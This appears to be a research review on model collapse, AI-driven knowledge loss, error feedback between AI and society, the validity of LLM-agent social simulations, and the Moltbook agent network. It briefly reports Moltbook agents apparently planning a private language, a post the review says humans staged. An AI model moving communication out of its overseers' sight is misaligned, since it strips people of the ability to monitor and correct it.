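As more online text comes from AI, developers increasingly risk training new models on the output of old ones. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degenerate when this happens repeatedly, as Kallel and El Louadi recount in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026). In this process, called model collapse, rare content disappears first.

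Suppose each generation of a model can reproduce only 100 texts drawn at random from the previous generation's output. The draw will leave out some rare texts by chance, and no later generation can recover them. The chance that two randomly chosen texts differ falls by an average of 1% per generation. After 100 generations it averages 37% of its original value, and it eventually reaches zero.

If a tenth of each draw comes from the original human texts, that chance levels off at about 95% of its original value, because lost texts keep coming back. Real models learn from far more than 100 texts and make other kinds of error, but the remedy also works for them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models avoided collapse when developers added generated data to the original data instead of replacing it.

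Developers can therefore largely prevent model collapse, as long as they can tell which text people wrote. Model collapse also concerns AI models, not human knowledge. An archive of old human writing would keep models varied, but it would not contain anything people discovered later.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

Suppose a programmer spends a day tracking down an unusual bug and then posts the solution online. The work solves the programmer's own problem and adds a little to programmers' shared knowledge. If an AI agent finds the bug instead, the programmer saves a day, but nobody else learns anything.

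Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this side effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model, people need general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as one patient's symptoms. Effort produces both, but people decide how much effort to make based only on the benefit to their own situation. AI provides knowledge of that situation, so they make less effort. General knowledge goes out of date, and the stock shrinks when people make less effort to renew it.

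A smaller stock of general knowledge makes effort less rewarding, because knowing a patient's symptoms is useless to someone who does not understand the disease. People then make even less effort. In the worst case, general knowledge falls to zero, and the AI's accurate advice about each case becomes worthless because nobody can use it.

This spiral requires people's effort to respond very strongly to rewards. In the model, the burden of effort *e* is *e*^α/α, and people work until the added burden of a little more effort equals the added reward. Effort then equals the reward raised to the power 1/(α − 1), so if α is 2, halving the reward halves the effort. A total loss of knowledge is self-sustaining only if α is below 1.25, which means that halving the reward cuts effort to less than a sixteenth.

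If people do respond that strongly, then the more accurate the AI is, the smaller the loss of knowledge needed to start a self-reinforcing decline. Once the AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses no matter how much there was to begin with. If people respond less strongly, AI can still reduce general knowledge, but it will not wipe it out.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the model's conclusions depend on how sharply people cut their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate. Doctors and engineers also work hard because of professional standards, curiosity and employers' demands. Those motives would have to be weak for effort to fall to a sixteenth of its previous level.

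The basic version of the model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge of its own. That is already untrue in some fields, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped design new proteins. In an extension, they let AI generate data that partly replaces human effort. The trap still exists, but some general knowledge remains in it.

The best evidence for the first step of the argument comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused the fall, but it does not show that programmers know less. As Kallel and El Louadi note, programmers may now do the same reasoning in private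 chats and company documents. Some of the missing questions may also have been ones that the site had already answered.

How people use the time they save matters just as much. A programmer who uses the free day to write a guide for others adds more to public knowledge than the original post would have. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people regularly did this, the central mechanism would fail. Studies of AI at work have found large productivity gains but have not measured what the workers then contributed to public knowledge.

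In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, sharing and pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps, and Kallel and El Louadi favour this too. In the model, a regulator could also prevent collapse by deliberately making AI advice less accurate, but Kallel and El Louadi consider that politically infeasible. It would also be hard to justify to a patient while the most important number in the model remains unknown.

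### When errors pass between AI and society

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, hold people's effort fixed and ask whether errors grow as they pass back and forth between people and AI. Their model tracks two quantities: the average error in what people believe, *E*, and the error in what AI tells them, *Q*. Without any regulation, the long-run equations are

next *E* = (1 − *d*)[(1 − *m*)*aE* + *mQ*]

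next *Q* = *gQ* + (1 − *g*)*E*.

Here *m* is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and *d* is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each round. The amplification factor, *a*, is how much errors grow as people repeat them to one another, for example because a platform promotes sensational posts. When developers retrain the AI, *g* is the weight of older data, and the rest of the training data reflects what people currently believe.

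Errors die out if (1 − *d*)[(1 − *m*)*a* + *m*] is below 1, and grow without limit if it is above 1. The threshold works like R = 1 for an infection. If people catch 10% of errors in each round, the results are:

| Amplification, *a* | AI's share, *m* | Value | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20% | 0.97 | die out |
| 1.2 | 20% | 1.04 | grow |
| 1.2 | 50% | 0.99 | die out |
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.08 | grow |

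Raising amplification (*a*) from 1.1 to 1.2 is enough to make errors grow in a previously stable society. In the third row, adding more AI restores stability. The last row shows that with *a* at 1.2, errors would grow even without AI. People magnify one another's errors by 20%, whereas the AI passes on its own errors without magnifying them, so replacing conversation with AI slows the growth.

The same reasoning applies to any values, because the expression is a weighted average of (1 − *d*)*a*, the value without AI, and 1 − *d*, which is always below 1. In this version of the model, a society that is stable without AI, meaning that errors die out, therefore stays stable however much AI people use. AI can still fail to stabilise an unstable society.

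This undercuts one of the paper's policy conclusions. Bos and Bosi propose that a regulator filter out a share of AI's errors, and they calculate the smallest share that keeps the system stable. They state that this required share rises with AI use whenever society would be stable without AI. But in that case their formula gives a negative number, so no filter is needed. When society would be unstable without AI, the required share falls as AI use rises. With *a* at 1.2, the regulator must filter out about 24% of AI's errors if AI's share is 20%, and none if it is 50%. Bos and Bosi do acknowledge that AI's share can either increase or reduce stability.

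AI can still do harm in the model by raising the level of error. Suppose the AI makes the same amount of error, *Q*, in every round, whatever people believe. With *a* at 1 and *d* at 10%, people's average error settles at 0.64*Q* when AI supplies 20% of their information, and at 0.82*Q* when it supplies half. A filter would reduce this error in proportion. This is a good reason to check AI's output, though the problem is much more ordinary than collapse.

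Bos and Bosi derive their results without estimating *a* from data. The repost rates on Twitter and Weibo can't replace such an estimate because they count posts, not errors in what people believe. One reason to doubt that *a* is high enough for collapse on most subjects is that errors would then have grown without limit before AI existed. Social media may since have raised *a* on some subjects. To test a subject, researchers could measure how far people's beliefs about a checkable fact are from the truth, let them discuss it in groups without AI, and measure again. If the average error grew over repeated rounds, (1 − *d*)*a* would be above 1 for that subject.

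## What populations of AI agents show about people and about themselves

In a traditional agent-based model such as Deffuant's, the modeller decides in advance how people react to one another. A language model can instead read a message and respond to its content, so many researchers now simulate people with LLM agents, which use a language model to make decisions.

Researchers can also study groups of language models for their own sake, rather than as stand-ins for people, because companies are deploying AI agents that deal with one another. Uniform behavior makes a simulation a poor guide to people, but it is a useful finding in a study of the agents a company deploys.

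### A rumour among simulated people

Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, placed a GPT-4o-mini agent at every node of a network. Each agent's prompt gave it a name, age, job, personality and willingness to accept and spread rumours. The prompt also contained the posts the agent could see, the rumours it already believed and the four rumours under test. At each of 500 steps, the program chose one agent, which wrote a post for its neighbours and updated its belief in each rumour.

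This design avoids some crude assumptions of standard contagion models, such as a fixed chance that a rumour passes along each link, whatever it is about. These agents mostly rejected rumours about history and engineering but were more open to one about a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park. Hu and colleagues did not program that difference. They suggest that it reflects what the model learned in training, but they cannot check this because the training data are secret.

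Depending on the set-up, a rumour reached anywhere from none of the agents to 83% of them. All four rumours spread widely only when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. Rumours also spread less when the researchers gave the agents more resistant personas, which is unsurprising because the prompts specified how willing each agent was to accept a rumour.

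The effect of the network is harder to interpret. A rumour reached up to half the agents in a network with four links per agent. Rumours spread less widely in networks with about eight links per agent, and least widely in part of Facebook's network, with about 20. Watts's model would predict this pattern if one believing neighbour among many has little influence. But every simulation lasted 500 steps, so agents averaged five turns each in the networks of 100 agents and only three in the Facebook network of 168. Rumours may have had less time to spread in the Facebook network. Hu and colleagues compared these settings with one another and not with a real rumour, so the results do not show which setting, if any, resembles a society.

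Set-up mattered just as much in Maurya, Shukla and colleagues' *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o rewrote each of ten news articles 30 times in a row while playing one of 21 personas, and the researchers checked how many of ten facts each version still contained. The average number of missing facts ranged from almost none to about ten, depending on the persona and the article. The researchers label an average above three "propaganda". But omitting a fact counts the same as distorting it, so a persona that wrote very short summaries would also get that label.

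### Tests against real people

Language models can write convincing imitations of human discussion. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants real Reddit discussions beside ones that a language model had written on the same topics. Participants mistook the artificial discussion for the human one 39% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But whether a rumour spreads depends on what people do with it, and plausible text is weak evidence that simulated people would act as real people do.

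Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, showed the same 30 posts to 204 people and to 204 agents with matching personas, and compared how they responded. The average numbers of likes and comments did not differ significantly, though people shared slightly more. Vosoughi and colleagues had found that people on Twitter were more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, but the agents did not reproduce this pattern in a separate simulation of a whole network. Without fact-checking, agents run by GPT-4o shared true posts about 19 times per 100 posts and false ones four times per 100 (two shares in all). Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. A platform that used these agents to test a policy against false news would be testing it on a population that rarely shares false news.

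In a stricter test, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) repeated a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with language models in place of the human players. In each round, a player chose either to cooperate with all its neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. The researchers called the choices "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

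They first tried nine models, which cooperated at very different rates, and kept the version of Llama 4 that came closest to the human average. As with people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it mattered little whether everyone had the same number of neighbours or some had many more than others. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

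| Network | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal degrees, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Unequal degrees, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Equal degrees, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Unequal degrees, neighbours reshuffled each round | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

In three of the four conditions, the agents differed from one another much less than people did. People's chance of cooperating depended in a regular way on how many of their neighbours had just cooperated. The agents often reacted more strongly to that number, and in one condition, agents that had just defected reacted in the opposite direction to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some results closer to the human data but did not correct how the agents responded to their neighbours.

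Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also used a null model in which every player tosses the same weighted coin. In at least two of the four conditions, the coin reproduced the distribution of human behaviour better than the language model did. The coin had an advantage because the researchers set its weight to match the human average. Even so, a simulation with hundreds of language models should reproduce human behaviour better than a weighted coin does before anyone uses it to explain how people cooperate.

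The most damaging result for network research comes from *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026). The researchers used three surveys, two American and one South Korean, in which 1,571 people said whether they believed certain false claims and whether they would share them. They then gave language models each respondent's profile, including details about the people the respondent talked with, and asked the models to answer as that respondent.

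The simulated answers had roughly the right overall distribution, but they linked belief and sharing far too closely. The correlation between the two was 0.34 to 0.61 among people and 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulations. Real people share things they doubt, as a joke or to show which side they are on. The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers and 58% to 87% in the simulated ones. Part of this gap may exist because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models, which removes random variation, whereas each person answered only once.

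Averaging does not obviously explain their other finding. Among people, details of their personal networks helped to predict both belief and sharing. In the simulated answers, removing those details made almost no difference to the predictions, because attitudes such as trust in science accounted for nearly all of the predictive power. Choi and colleagues found that the models also mentioned attitudes far more often than those details in their written reasoning. A simulation of how rumours spread between friends would therefore rely on agents whose answers tend to depend little on what kind of friends they have.

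### The average persona

These failures share a pattern that *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls the "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting common responses, so the model reproduces what people typically do and leaves out much of the variety. In one game, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers (33, 50 and 66) but chose the numbers in between much less often than people do.

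A lack of variety can determine whether a cascade happens. Suppose each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the first person joins unprompted, which brings in the second, and so on until everyone has joined. If all 100 people instead have a threshold of 50, which is close to the same average, nobody joins. Threshold models of this kind go back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978, and Watts's model is one of them. A simulated population of LLM agents with the right average threshold but too little spread could therefore miss a cascade that would happen among people, or produce one that would not.

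Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with some kind of data on human behaviour. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those found that the agents varied less than people do. Of the 21 studies, nine asked questions for which variation matters a great deal, such as how polarisation arises, and only four of these checked both the average and the variation. Wu and colleagues accept that a simulation that matches only the average may still reveal broad collective patterns, as Schelling's identical agents did, but not exact proportions or the paths that individuals take.

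### Results that depend on formatting

Larooij and Törnberg were more critical in a review of attempts to validate such simulations. Bouleimen and colleagues quote their conclusion that validation remains "poorly addressed" and that even the most rigorous attempts do not establish that a model is accurate enough for its intended use, which is called operational validity. Larooij and Törnberg also argue that language models may worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling. Researchers cannot read the rule that a language model follows in the way that they can read Deffuant's rule and change its limit.

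Testing a simulation on past events is also less convincing than it was with older models. If a model "predicts" an election held before its training ended, the result may have been in its training data. Wu and colleagues warn that the model may still recognise the event even when names and dates are removed from the prompt. A clean test requires events that happened after training ended.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, add that a simulation should produce the same result when the researcher changes a detail that should not matter. They had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to act strategically and maximise their payoff. Cooperation fell by 76 percentage points when the researchers wrote these instructions as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph with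 the same meaning. The difference between formats was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only one point for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed the earlier rounds had little effect. A researcher who tried only one format, or only DeepSeek, would have missed the problem.

They also simulated 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation who posted and replied on a network. When agents with similar views were slightly more likely to be linked at the start, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. Real societies also differ in how often like-minded people are linked, so this result limits where a claim about echo chambers applies but doesn't discredit the simulation. Sensitivity to bullet points does cast doubt on a simulation, because bullet points don't correspond to anything in a real society.

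Ye and colleagues want stronger claims to get more checking, with the least for exploring an idea, more for explaining a mechanism, and the most for advising on policy. But stable results can still be wrong. For example, agents might refuse to share false news in every format and with every model, and still not behave like people.

A more modest design limits what the language model decides. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate the market for AI models and the benchmarks that rank them. Language models play a few institutions, such as developers, funders and a regulator, while fixed rules govern consumers and sales. The researchers can also run the whole market on fixed rules to see what the language models add. In the simulation, keeping a benchmark's questions secret usually brought its scores closer to users' satisfaction, but on a few benchmarks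 it widened the gap. They present this as a hypothesis to test, not a prediction.

### Conventions among agents

When researchers study AI agents in their own right, the agents do not need to resemble people. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that groups of language models developed shared conventions without central direction, and that a group could develop a strong bias towards one option even when its members showed no bias individually.

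A simple rule, much cruder than a language model, shows how a group can end up with a preference that its members barely have. Suppose agents choose between two words, A and B. In each round, every agent adopts whichever word it met in at least two of three random encounters. If a share x of the agents uses A, the share in the next round is

3x² − 2x³.

A large group split exactly in half stays split, but if 52% use A, that share rises to 53% and then to more than 99% after ten rounds. A lean too slight to notice in any single agent can therefore become a nearly unanimous convention across the group.

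Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, which never changes its choice, can impose a new convention on the rest. Under the simple rule, suppose everyone starts with A except a few agents that always use B. If these agents make up 10% of the population, the share using B stalls at about 17%. If they make up 12%, everyone else eventually switches to B. The tipping point is one in nine, or about 11%. This figure applies only to the simple rule, and the threshold for real agents would depend on how they weigh the choices they encounter.

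Agreement among language models can also have a common cause. Nearly all of Parikh's 105 models named the oak when asked for a tree, although none had communicated with another. Wu and colleagues ask whether the conventions in LLM populations reflect social dynamics or patterns the models learned in training. Comparing interacting agents with agents that choose alone helps to answer this. If a group shows a bias that none of its members shows alone, that suggests the bias came from interaction. However, individual tests could miss a bias of one or two percentage points, which the group could then magnify.

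### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and seemed to be a society of agents outside the laboratory. Its accounts debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and appeared to plan a private language. Meta agreed to buy the site in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

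The site's size depends on what one counts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports over two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed, an average of about 88 agents per account.

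The site resembled a human network in some ways. De Marzo and colleagues found that, as on human sites, a few agents and posts attracted most of the activity and interest in a post faded over time. Unlike on human sites, upvotes grew more slowly than the discussion under a post. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped 17,417 accounts from the first five days and found about as many links as in a human network of that size. But agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them. Ning Li found that this reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks, and that about 94% of comments responded to a post instead of to another comment.

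Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a small core of hubs and short paths between agents, and concluded that the hubs drove trends across the site. Li, Li and Zhou followed posts over time and concluded the opposite, describing what they saw as "interaction without influence". The average content of the site stabilized within days, but individual agents' posts stayed varied, and agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No agent remained influential for long.

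The second study is better evidence on this question, because an agent's central position shows only that it could reach many others. Evidence that it did has to come from a change in what the others do. Still, Li, Li and Zhou measured the content of posts, so their result does not rule out the spread of something narrower, such as a stock phrase. Ning Li cites work finding that about a third of messages in an early sample were duplicates of viral templates. The duplicates could come from agents copying one another, or from a common cause such as one owner giving many agents the same instructions.

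That problem affects every study of the site, because people could post through their own agents and, due to a security flaw, through other people's agents. Li, Li and Zhou treat Moltbook as a society with no human users, while Hou and Ji call it a hybrid of people and AI because people wrote the agents' prompts and goals. Ning Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person may prompt an agent at any moment. For each agent, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. He takes a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence, with values in between unclear. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.

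Both figures are rough. An agent that wakes on schedule may decide not to post. If it posts on a random share s of its wake-ups, its long-run score is √(1 − s), which is below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of them. The 15.3% is therefore probably too low. Outages can also raise the score. The site shut down for 44 hours in early February, and an agent that otherwise posted every four hours would score about 1.4 if one of its 21 gaps lasted that long, so any calculation that includes the shutdown would make some scheduled agents look human-influenced.

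Ning Li used the shutdown to check the method. Every agent needed a new login afterwards, and 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. This shows that agents with irregular timing had attentive owners, though those owners did not necessarily write the posts.

The evidence on the site's most famous moments is stronger. Ning Li traced six viral phenomena and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent. Human users staged the post about a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. In Ning Li's data, four accounts posting within a second of one another produced 32% of all comments. An unequal network can therefore result from a few busy operators as easily as from a social hierarchy among agents.

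### What carries over to agents at work

Moltbook's agents had little reason to respond to one another, since nothing they did depended on the answer. But a purchasing agent that receives a price from a supplier's agent has to act on it. Ning Li notes that companies already use tools such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents coordinate directly. So the lack of influence among agents on Moltbook is no reason to expect errors to stop at the first agent in a supply chain. The site's shallow structure doesn't apply to company agents either, because a company decides which of its agents exchange messages.

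The ratio of agents to owners is more relevant. If one company runs 88 agents with the same model and similar instructions, a mistake in those instructions can affect all of them at once.

Conventions are also likely to matter in commerce, because businesses want agents that can coordinate. Agents from different firms might settle on a common format for orders, which would be useful, or on treating a supplier's first offer as final, which would cost buyers money. Testing each firm's agents in isolation could miss habits that emerge only when they interact. The experiments show that such habits can emerge among language models, but not how often they do in commerce, where agents also have different goals, access to outside information and human supervisors.

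Some of the faults that make AI agents poor stand-ins for people are direct evidence about the agents themselves. Low variety is misleading in a model of voters, but among trading or hiring agents it is the monoculture that regulators worry about. The 76-point gap that Ye and colleagues found would spoil a study of human cooperation, but it also suggests that a company could change how its agent treats partners just by rewriting the instructions as a list, even if the meaning stays the same. The company would need to repeat its tests whenever it changed the format, as well as when it changed the model.
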